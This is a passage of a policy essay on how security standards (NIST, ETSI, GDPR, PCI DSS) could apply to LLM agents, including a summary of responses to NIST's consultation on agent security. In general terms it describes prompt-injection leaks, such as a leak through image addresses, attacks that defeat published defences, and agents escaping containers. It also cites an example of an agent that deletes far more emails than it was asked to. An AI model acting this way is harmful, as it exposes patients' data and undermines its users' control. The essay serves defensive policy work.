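A pass still can't show whether a request was prompted by the user or by a stranger's letter. One commenter on NIST's post objected that permissions control what an agent can access but not how it uses that access. Identity checks also work less well when the agent belongs to a customer. If a patient gives a personal agent their password, the clinic's website may be unable to tell the agent from the patient.

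In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. A second post on agents, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed on 27 October. The token guidelines are the most definitive publication so far; the rest is a concept paper and blog posts, with further publications planned.

### Two broader documents

NIST's Cyber AI Profile is more general than the overlays. It applies the agency's Cybersecurity Framework, a list of outcomes such as knowing what systems an organisation has, to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. A manager could use the Profile to decide what to work on first, but a developer would need more specific guidance on what to build. The idea for the overlays came from a workshop on the Profile, where participants wanted something closer to implementation. NIST published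 a preliminary draft of the Profile in December 2025 and held another workshop the following month.

ETSI went further in early 2026, when it published EN 304 223, which turned its earlier technical specification, TS 104 223, into a full European Standard. National standards bodies vote on European Standards and must then adopt them in place of any conflicting national standard. Organisations can still choose whether to comply, unless a law or contract requires it.

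EN 304 223 sets out 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal. It calls for developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and to assess the risk of those permissions. It has no equivalent of NIST's three baselines, so the same text applies to the manuals assistant and the inbox assistant, and differences in their safeguards have to come from the risk assessment.

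Its most useful feature for LLM tools may be that it divides duties among developers, operators and "data custodians", who control permission to use the data. In the Copilot and Supabase cases, this division determined who could fix the flaw. A standard that assigns each duty to someone able to carry it out would make Microsoft responsible for inspecting its own servers and a clinic responsible for deciding what its receptionist may read.

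### The EU's impact assessments

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a common procedure, the data-protection impact assessment, before an organisation uses personal data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people. The law lists large-scale use of health data as one such case.

The assessment must describe what the organisation will do with the data and why, examine whether this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out measures to deal with them. If the risk would remain high despite these measures, the organisation must consult the regulator before it starts. The regulator normally has up to eight weeks to respond and can extend this by six.

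The law does not prescribe the measures. A clinic might have a receptionist send every reply, or bar the assistant from opening psychiatric notes, and either could be acceptable. One assessment can cover several similar uses with similar risks, so a chain of clinics could assess an inbox assistant once for all its branches. It could not reuse an assessment of the manuals assistant for the inbox assistant.

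Two other provisions suit LLM tools particularly well. The organisation must review the assessment when the risk changes, for example if the clinic connects the manuals assistant to patient files. It must also seek the views of the people affected, or their representatives, "where appropriate". This provides a way to take patients' views into account, which the developer guidance in the previous section lacked, though an organisation may decide that asking isn't appropriate.

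A data protection impact assessment depends heavily on who carries it out. Someone who doesn't know that an image's web address can be used to leak data would probably write that a receptionist checks all outgoing messages, and treat that as enough. Regulators see few assessments in advance, because organisations have to submit them only when they themselves conclude that the remaining risk is high. The duty to carry one out applies only to personal data, so it doesn't cover other sensitive material such as a company's source code. The GDPR's introductory text also says that an individual doctor's use of patients' data should not count as large-scale, although a leak could do each patient just as much harm.

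A better assessment form would fix some of these problems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a common template and method for the whole EU. A supplement for LLM tools could require even assessors who had never heard of prompt injection to find out who can write text that the model will read, whose permissions it uses, and how data could leave.

### Why payment-card rules can be so specific

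Unlike most of these documents, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) prescribes particular safeguards. The major card companies created it and enforce it mainly through contracts with banks and shops. It isn't a law in most places, but a shop that wants to accept cards may have little choice but to follow it.

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) requires businesses to make stored card numbers unreadable, for instance by encrypting them. Most screens may show only the first few digits and the last four. Shops may not keep the three- or four-digit security code after a payment is authorised, even if it is encrypted. Passwords should normally have at least 12 characters. Outside specialists must scan internet-facing systems at least every three months.

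These rules can be the same for a hospital and a shoe shop because a card number is the same kind of data in both. It has a standard format with a check digit, so software can search for it. A thief can use it in much the same way wherever it came from. The shop needs it only to take a payment and rarely needs the full number afterwards. By contrast, a psychiatrist's notes have no fixed format, the harm they can cause depends on who reads them, and the clinic keeps them so that staff can read them again.

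Even PCI DSS allows for differences between businesses. Since version 4.0, a business can meet many requirements with a control it designed itself if it shows an assessor that the control achieves the stated objective. It can set the frequency of some checks through its own risk analysis. It must also trace everywhere card data travels, which is the kind of tracing Cline got wrong with its shared store.

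Many shops reduce the problem by never handling card numbers. They send the customer to a payment company's page and receive a substitute number that is useless to a thief. Developers can do the same with a chatbot by giving the customer a link to the payment page, which keeps the card number out of the prompt. Some customers will type it into the chat anyway, but a filter can catch most card numbers by their format.

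Passwords and access keys are probably the closest equivalent in LLM tools, since they have a narrow purpose and many have a recognisable format. A standard could therefore require hiding them from the model, as NVIDIA and OpenAI advise.

For other data, a standards body could imitate PCI DSS by writing a standard for a very narrow use. A standard for assistants that tell patients their appointment times, for example, could require the software to send a time only to the address in that patient's file. Clinics could adopt this rule with little further thought, and an assessor could test it in an afternoon. But the standard would not cover test results, repeat prescriptions or a parent asking about a child, and each of these would need its own standard.

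## What companies and researchers told the US government could be standardised

In January 2026, CAISI, NIST's centre for evaluating AI models, asked the public how to make agents secure. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers five topics: threats, security practices, ways to assess a system, limits on where an agent operates, and wider matters such as research. One question is how much a safeguard's effectiveness varies with the model, the tools, the use case and how an organisation deploys the agent. This is close to asking whether good practice in one deployment would also work in another.

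NIST listed nine questions for respondents to prioritise if they had little time, and the question about how safeguards vary was not one of them. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (2026), a roundup of the responses by Wallsten and Lam of the Tech Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, lists about 70 respondents. Only nine of these specifically answered that question, so the consultation produced less direct evidence on it than the number of respondents suggests. Others may have covered it in more general answers.

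NIST also excluded chatbots and document-search tools that don't act autonomously, unless they affect an agent's security. Of the clinic's three assistants, only the inbox assistant would clearly be covered. The responses are therefore of little use for understanding problems like the receptionist learning what is in the psychiatrist's notes.

### What most respondents agreed on

More than 930 organisations and individuals had commented by the 9 March deadline, according to Cybersecurity Dive, which took the figure from the official docket. Wallsten and Lam counted over 80 substantive comments from AI developers, banks, defence contractors, security companies, universities and trade associations.

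CAISI's own summary, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), came out in May as NIST AI 800-5. Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new threats, that security worries are holding back adoption, and that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to promote standards, offer guidance on implementation and help organisations share information.

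These points are general enough that someone who wants compulsory sandboxes and someone who wants a voluntary checklist could both accept them. A more specific point of agreement, and the most common position Wallsten and Lam found, was that NIST should add to its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) all took this view. ACT | The App Association (2026), which represents small software companies, says that their main obstacles are uncertainty, fragmented rules and high fixed costs, and that a parallel framework would add complexity.

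Several respondents identified gaps in the existing documents. In *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), Siskind, Shea and Chernin point out that SP 800-53 assumes an organisation can trace each action to a particular person or program. This becomes difficult when agents create other agents. NIST's guide to developing generative AI securely covers the model but not its deployment.

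Anthropic found a similar gap in SP 800-61, NIST's guide to handling security incidents. All seven of the guide's examples begin with "an attacker". Anthropic's counterexample is an agent that misreads an ambiguous request to delete emails. The user wants to delete only the emails that one person sent last month, but the agent deletes all emails from last month and all emails from that person. Nobody has attacked the system, and the agent has permission to delete emails.

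NIST has begun to respond to this criticism. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), announced in November, reports on a meeting of more than 400 people in May. The report covers harm from malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks, and lists an update to SP 800-61 among the areas for future work.

### Anthropic's gradient

In the submission that described its four layers, Anthropic also argues that some safeguards are easier to standardise than others. It considers the model's resistance to prompt injection and the classifiers that detect attacks the easiest, because they are fairly similar across products and testers can evaluate them in a standard way. It considers product controls, such as when to ask the user for approval, the hardest to standardise from outside, because they depend on who the users are and how they work.

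Anthropic therefore advises NIST to focus on definitions and measurement at the model level. If NIST does write standards for products, Anthropic says NIST will need enough resources to keep up with the products and a clear idea of what the standards would add.

Data on how people use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, gives this argument some support. Experienced users let the agent act without approval about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often while it works. New users tend to review each action before it happens. A standard that required approval for every action would match how new users already work, but experienced users would probably approve many of the requests without checking them. These figures come from one company's product, though, and clinic staff may behave differently from programmers.

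Testers can use the same method in every setting, but a result from one setting may not hold in another. In Anthropic's own tests, for example, Sonnet 5 resisted attacks better than Opus 5 in coding but worse in computer use.

Anthropic writes that existing tests tend to examine models in isolation, in environments that "look nothing like how agents are actually deployed". It wants reusable test environments that organisations can quickly set up to resemble their own deployments, because each realistic test currently needs its own engineering project. TechNet (2026), a trade association of technology executives, similarly wants testers to examine whole systems, including their tools and outside data. A standard based on these proposals would give organisations a common test procedure, and each would get its own result.

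Even with a reliable result, each organisation would have to decide what was good enough. Wallsten and Lam report that researchers at Princeton argued that agents in critical infrastructure need to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable. If the clinic's inbox assistant handled 200 emails a day, it would make a mistake about every five days at 99.9% and every 500 days at 99.999%. The clinic might tolerate a badly worded reply every five days, but not a leaked medical record.

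### An enforced limit outside the model

Other respondents put less trust in the model. Wallsten and Lam report that Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum all argued for at least one "deterministic" layer of enforcement outside the model, meaning ordinary software that applies the same rule whatever text the model produces.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), a non-profit supported by leading AI developers, recommends combining deterministic controls with "dynamic, reasoning-based defenses". It does not explicitly call for an enforced limit in every deployment, but it describes prompt injection as an unsolved weakness of language models, which is a good reason not to rely on the model alone.

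The software trade association BSA was more doubtful about fixed rules. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it said agents are hard to control with such rules because they switch between tools and behave unpredictably. This is a serious problem for a rule that tries to describe normal behaviour, but it matters less for a rule about where data can go. For example, if the clinic's mail server sends appointment times only to the address in the patient's file, nobody has to predict what the agent will try.

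Anthropic's gradient supports standards for the model, while the case for an enforced limit supports standards for what surrounds it. Both can be right, because the gradient is about what outsiders can easily standardise and the case for a limit is about what reduces damage.

If a laboratory certified that the clinic's model resists 99.9% of a fixed set of attacks, the certificate would be the same for the manuals assistant and the inbox assistant, although only the inbox assistant can send a patient's records to a stranger. The mail server's address rule would protect patients even if the clinic switched to a weaker model. However, the clinic would have to keep the addresses up to date and decide what to do about parents and carers. A hospital might also need to write to referring doctors.

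A standard could therefore require software outside the model to restrict where private data can go, and leave each organisation to list the permitted destinations. The rule would apply to any deployment that handles private data and can send messages.

Anthropic doesn't oppose such limits, and recommends sandboxes, narrowly limited credentials and separate sessions, with more protection for agents that can reach more. These controls belong to the environment, the layer furthest from the model, yet they work much the same way everywhere. A bank and a clinic can use the same sandbox software but allow different files and network addresses. Distance from the model therefore doesn't always make a control harder to standardise, because organisations may be able to share a mechanism even when they need different settings.

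Respondents also disagreed about how precisely to specify the mechanism. Wallsten and Lam report that Cognition AI, which makes the coding agent Devin, wants agents to run in virtual machines instead of containers. Containers on one computer share the core of its operating system, so a flaw there could let an agent escape. A standard that required only "isolation" would leave this choice to developers who may not know the difference, but requiring virtual machines everywhere would add expense for agents that never run code.

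### How specific and how binding

The argument over "prescriptive" standards is about both how much detail a standard should contain and whether anyone should have to follow it. These questions are separate, because a detailed standard can be voluntary and a law can be vague.

NIST is not a regulator, and it announced that the responses would inform voluntary guidelines (NIST, 2026). Siskind and her co-authors at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, instead propose minimum engineering requirements that federal purchasing rules would make mandatory. These would cover what an agent has authority to do, how it calls tools, how people control changes to it, and how its operators contain it.

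They argue that most agent failures are "authority failures", meaning that somebody allowed the agent to do something it should never have been able to do. They give no count to support "most", but the Supabase and Cline cases fit the description. Their remedy adapts a method from Idaho National Laboratory, in which engineers list the outcomes they cannot accept, trace how each could happen, and redesign the system to prevent it. The clinic might list a stranger receiving a patient's records as one such outcome, then check whether replies, links or images could leak them.

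This is another common procedure, and it is demanding. Siskind and colleagues acknowledge that it works best for clearly defined scenarios and needs monitoring and human oversight alongside it. They designed their proposals for federal agencies, and a four-doctor practice would have more trouble finding someone to do the work.

Trade associations mostly wanted voluntary guidance with room for different designs. CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, asked for flexibility. Two banking associations asked for guidance specific to finance and for examples that banks could adapt to their own risks. TechNet warned that premature rules could "freeze security approaches in place" before anyone knows which work best.

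That is a good argument against requiring a particular product or design, but a weaker one against requiring simple precautions such as hiding passwords from the model, which was sensible before MCP existed and still is.

TechNet pointed to aviation as a model, where regulators set standards for outcomes and let manufacturers choose the design. But aircraft makers must meet those standards, so the comparison supports letting companies choose how to comply much better than it supports making compliance voluntary. Outcome standards also need an agreed way to measure the outcome, and Anthropic told NIST that agent security still lacks one.

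In *CRA and CCC's Response to the Notice of Request for Information* (2026), academic computer scientists Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues stress that an agent's risk depends on who uses it, for what and in what context. They still want NIST to turn "human-in-the-loop" into specific practices that people can test, though they accept that NIST cannot force anyone to adopt its advice. For coding agents, NIST would define who is accountable, when someone must review the agent's work, what to document and how to judge whether the oversight is adequate.

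The clinic could apply the last of these by secretly adding malicious drafts to the receptionist's queue and counting how many she catches. A standard could require this test for any agent that relies on human approval. The test would be much more informative than a policy document stating that a person reviews every message.

### Small firms and competition

ACT agrees that the same model can be safe in one deployment and unsafe in another. It wants a baseline that most developers can meet, with stricter expectations for riskier uses. To decide which expectations apply to an agent, an assessor would consider five factors: the external actions it can take; how bounded its environment is; its privileges, tools and sensitive data; human oversight of serious actions; and the documentation.

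This list is short enough for a small company to use, but it does not explicitly cover who can supply text that the model reads. One agent might read only messages from staff while another reads email from strangers, even if both have the same tools and data. An assessor might notice this difference when considering the environment, but it is important enough to have its own item on the list.

ACT mainly fears that NIST will write guidance for companies with compliance departments and large security budgets. It cites a Reuters report that high costs, uncertainty and a shortage of auditors under the US defence department's cybersecurity certification scheme led some small suppliers to reconsider or leave defence work. The report doesn't establish whether the scheme improved security enough to justify this, but it shows that a security requirement can change who competes.

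TechNet and Anthropic both raised concerns about competition, so Wallsten and Lam aren't quite right that ACT was the only respondent to do so directly. TechNet warned against "pay to play" systems for identifying agents, in which expensive certificates or private registries could exclude start-ups and open-source projects. Anthropic worried that companies between agents and websites would use identification to block agents or charge them for access. Both have a commercial interest, since Anthropic and many of TechNet's members build agents and would have to pay these fees.

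Wallsten and Lam think a single company is unlikely to shape the whole framework to its advantage at present, because the respondents work in many parts of the industry and no part is concentrated enough. They are more concerned about NIST's choice of technical design. If NIST adopts one company's system for identifying agents, everyone else will have to build software to match, and that company will gain a lasting advantage. An open standard that several suppliers can implement would reduce this risk.

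Wallsten and Lam also argue that making the standard voluntary would not remove these effects. A court hearing a negligence claim might use a NIST standard to decide what a reasonable organisation would have done. Government buyers might write it into contracts, and insurers might use it to decide whom to cover and at what price. They cite no cases involving agents to support this prediction, but PCI DSS already works in a similar way, binding many shops without being law.

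Suppose the clinic's inbox assistant leaks a record and the patient sues. Even if the clinic never agreed to follow NIST's guidance, its lawyers could have to explain why it didn't. If the guidance called only for "appropriate" limits, the two sides could argue at length over what that meant, and a large company can afford that argument more easily than a small one. Small firms might therefore be better off with a few precise, inexpensive requirements than with flexible guidance. This may be why ACT asks for clarity about what is acceptable as well as lighter burdens.

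### How much weight the responses deserve

Respondents to NIST volunteered, and many sell what they recommend. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that identity infrastructure was a "critical and underexamined dimension" of agent security. Okta, which sells identity software, wants organisations to treat agents as "first-class digital identities". Elastic, which sells monitoring software, proposed a security centre that monitors agents and isolates suspicious ones. These respondents know their fields well and may all be right, but the number who recommend a control partly reflects how many companies sell it.

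Statements that could harm the speaker's interests deserve more weight. The Frontier Model Forum had little to gain commercially from telling the government that its members' products have an unsolved weakness. Technical reasons are also useful, whoever gives them. Cognition has an interest in how customers run coding agents, but an engineer can check that containers share an operating system's core.

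Wallsten and Lam's list of commenters includes banks, defence companies and California's privacy regulator, but no hospital or patients' group, although some may be among the hundreds of commenters it leaves out. Hospitals and patients would be among those most affected, because hospitals would have to choose many of the local settings that a general standard leaves open, and patients would suffer from bad choices.

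Agreement among respondents helps NIST judge whether organisations would accept a standard. If Amazon and an association of small developers both want additions to existing frameworks, NIST can expect less resistance to an overlay than to a new regime. But their agreement is not evidence that an overlay would prevent leaks. CSET and the Foundation for American Innovation, for example, rejected the idea that "the model will refuse" is an adequate safeguard, citing attacks that beat published defences more than 90% of the time. This result, which appears to be from Nasr and colleagues, is strong evidence because of the experiment, however many respondents cited it.
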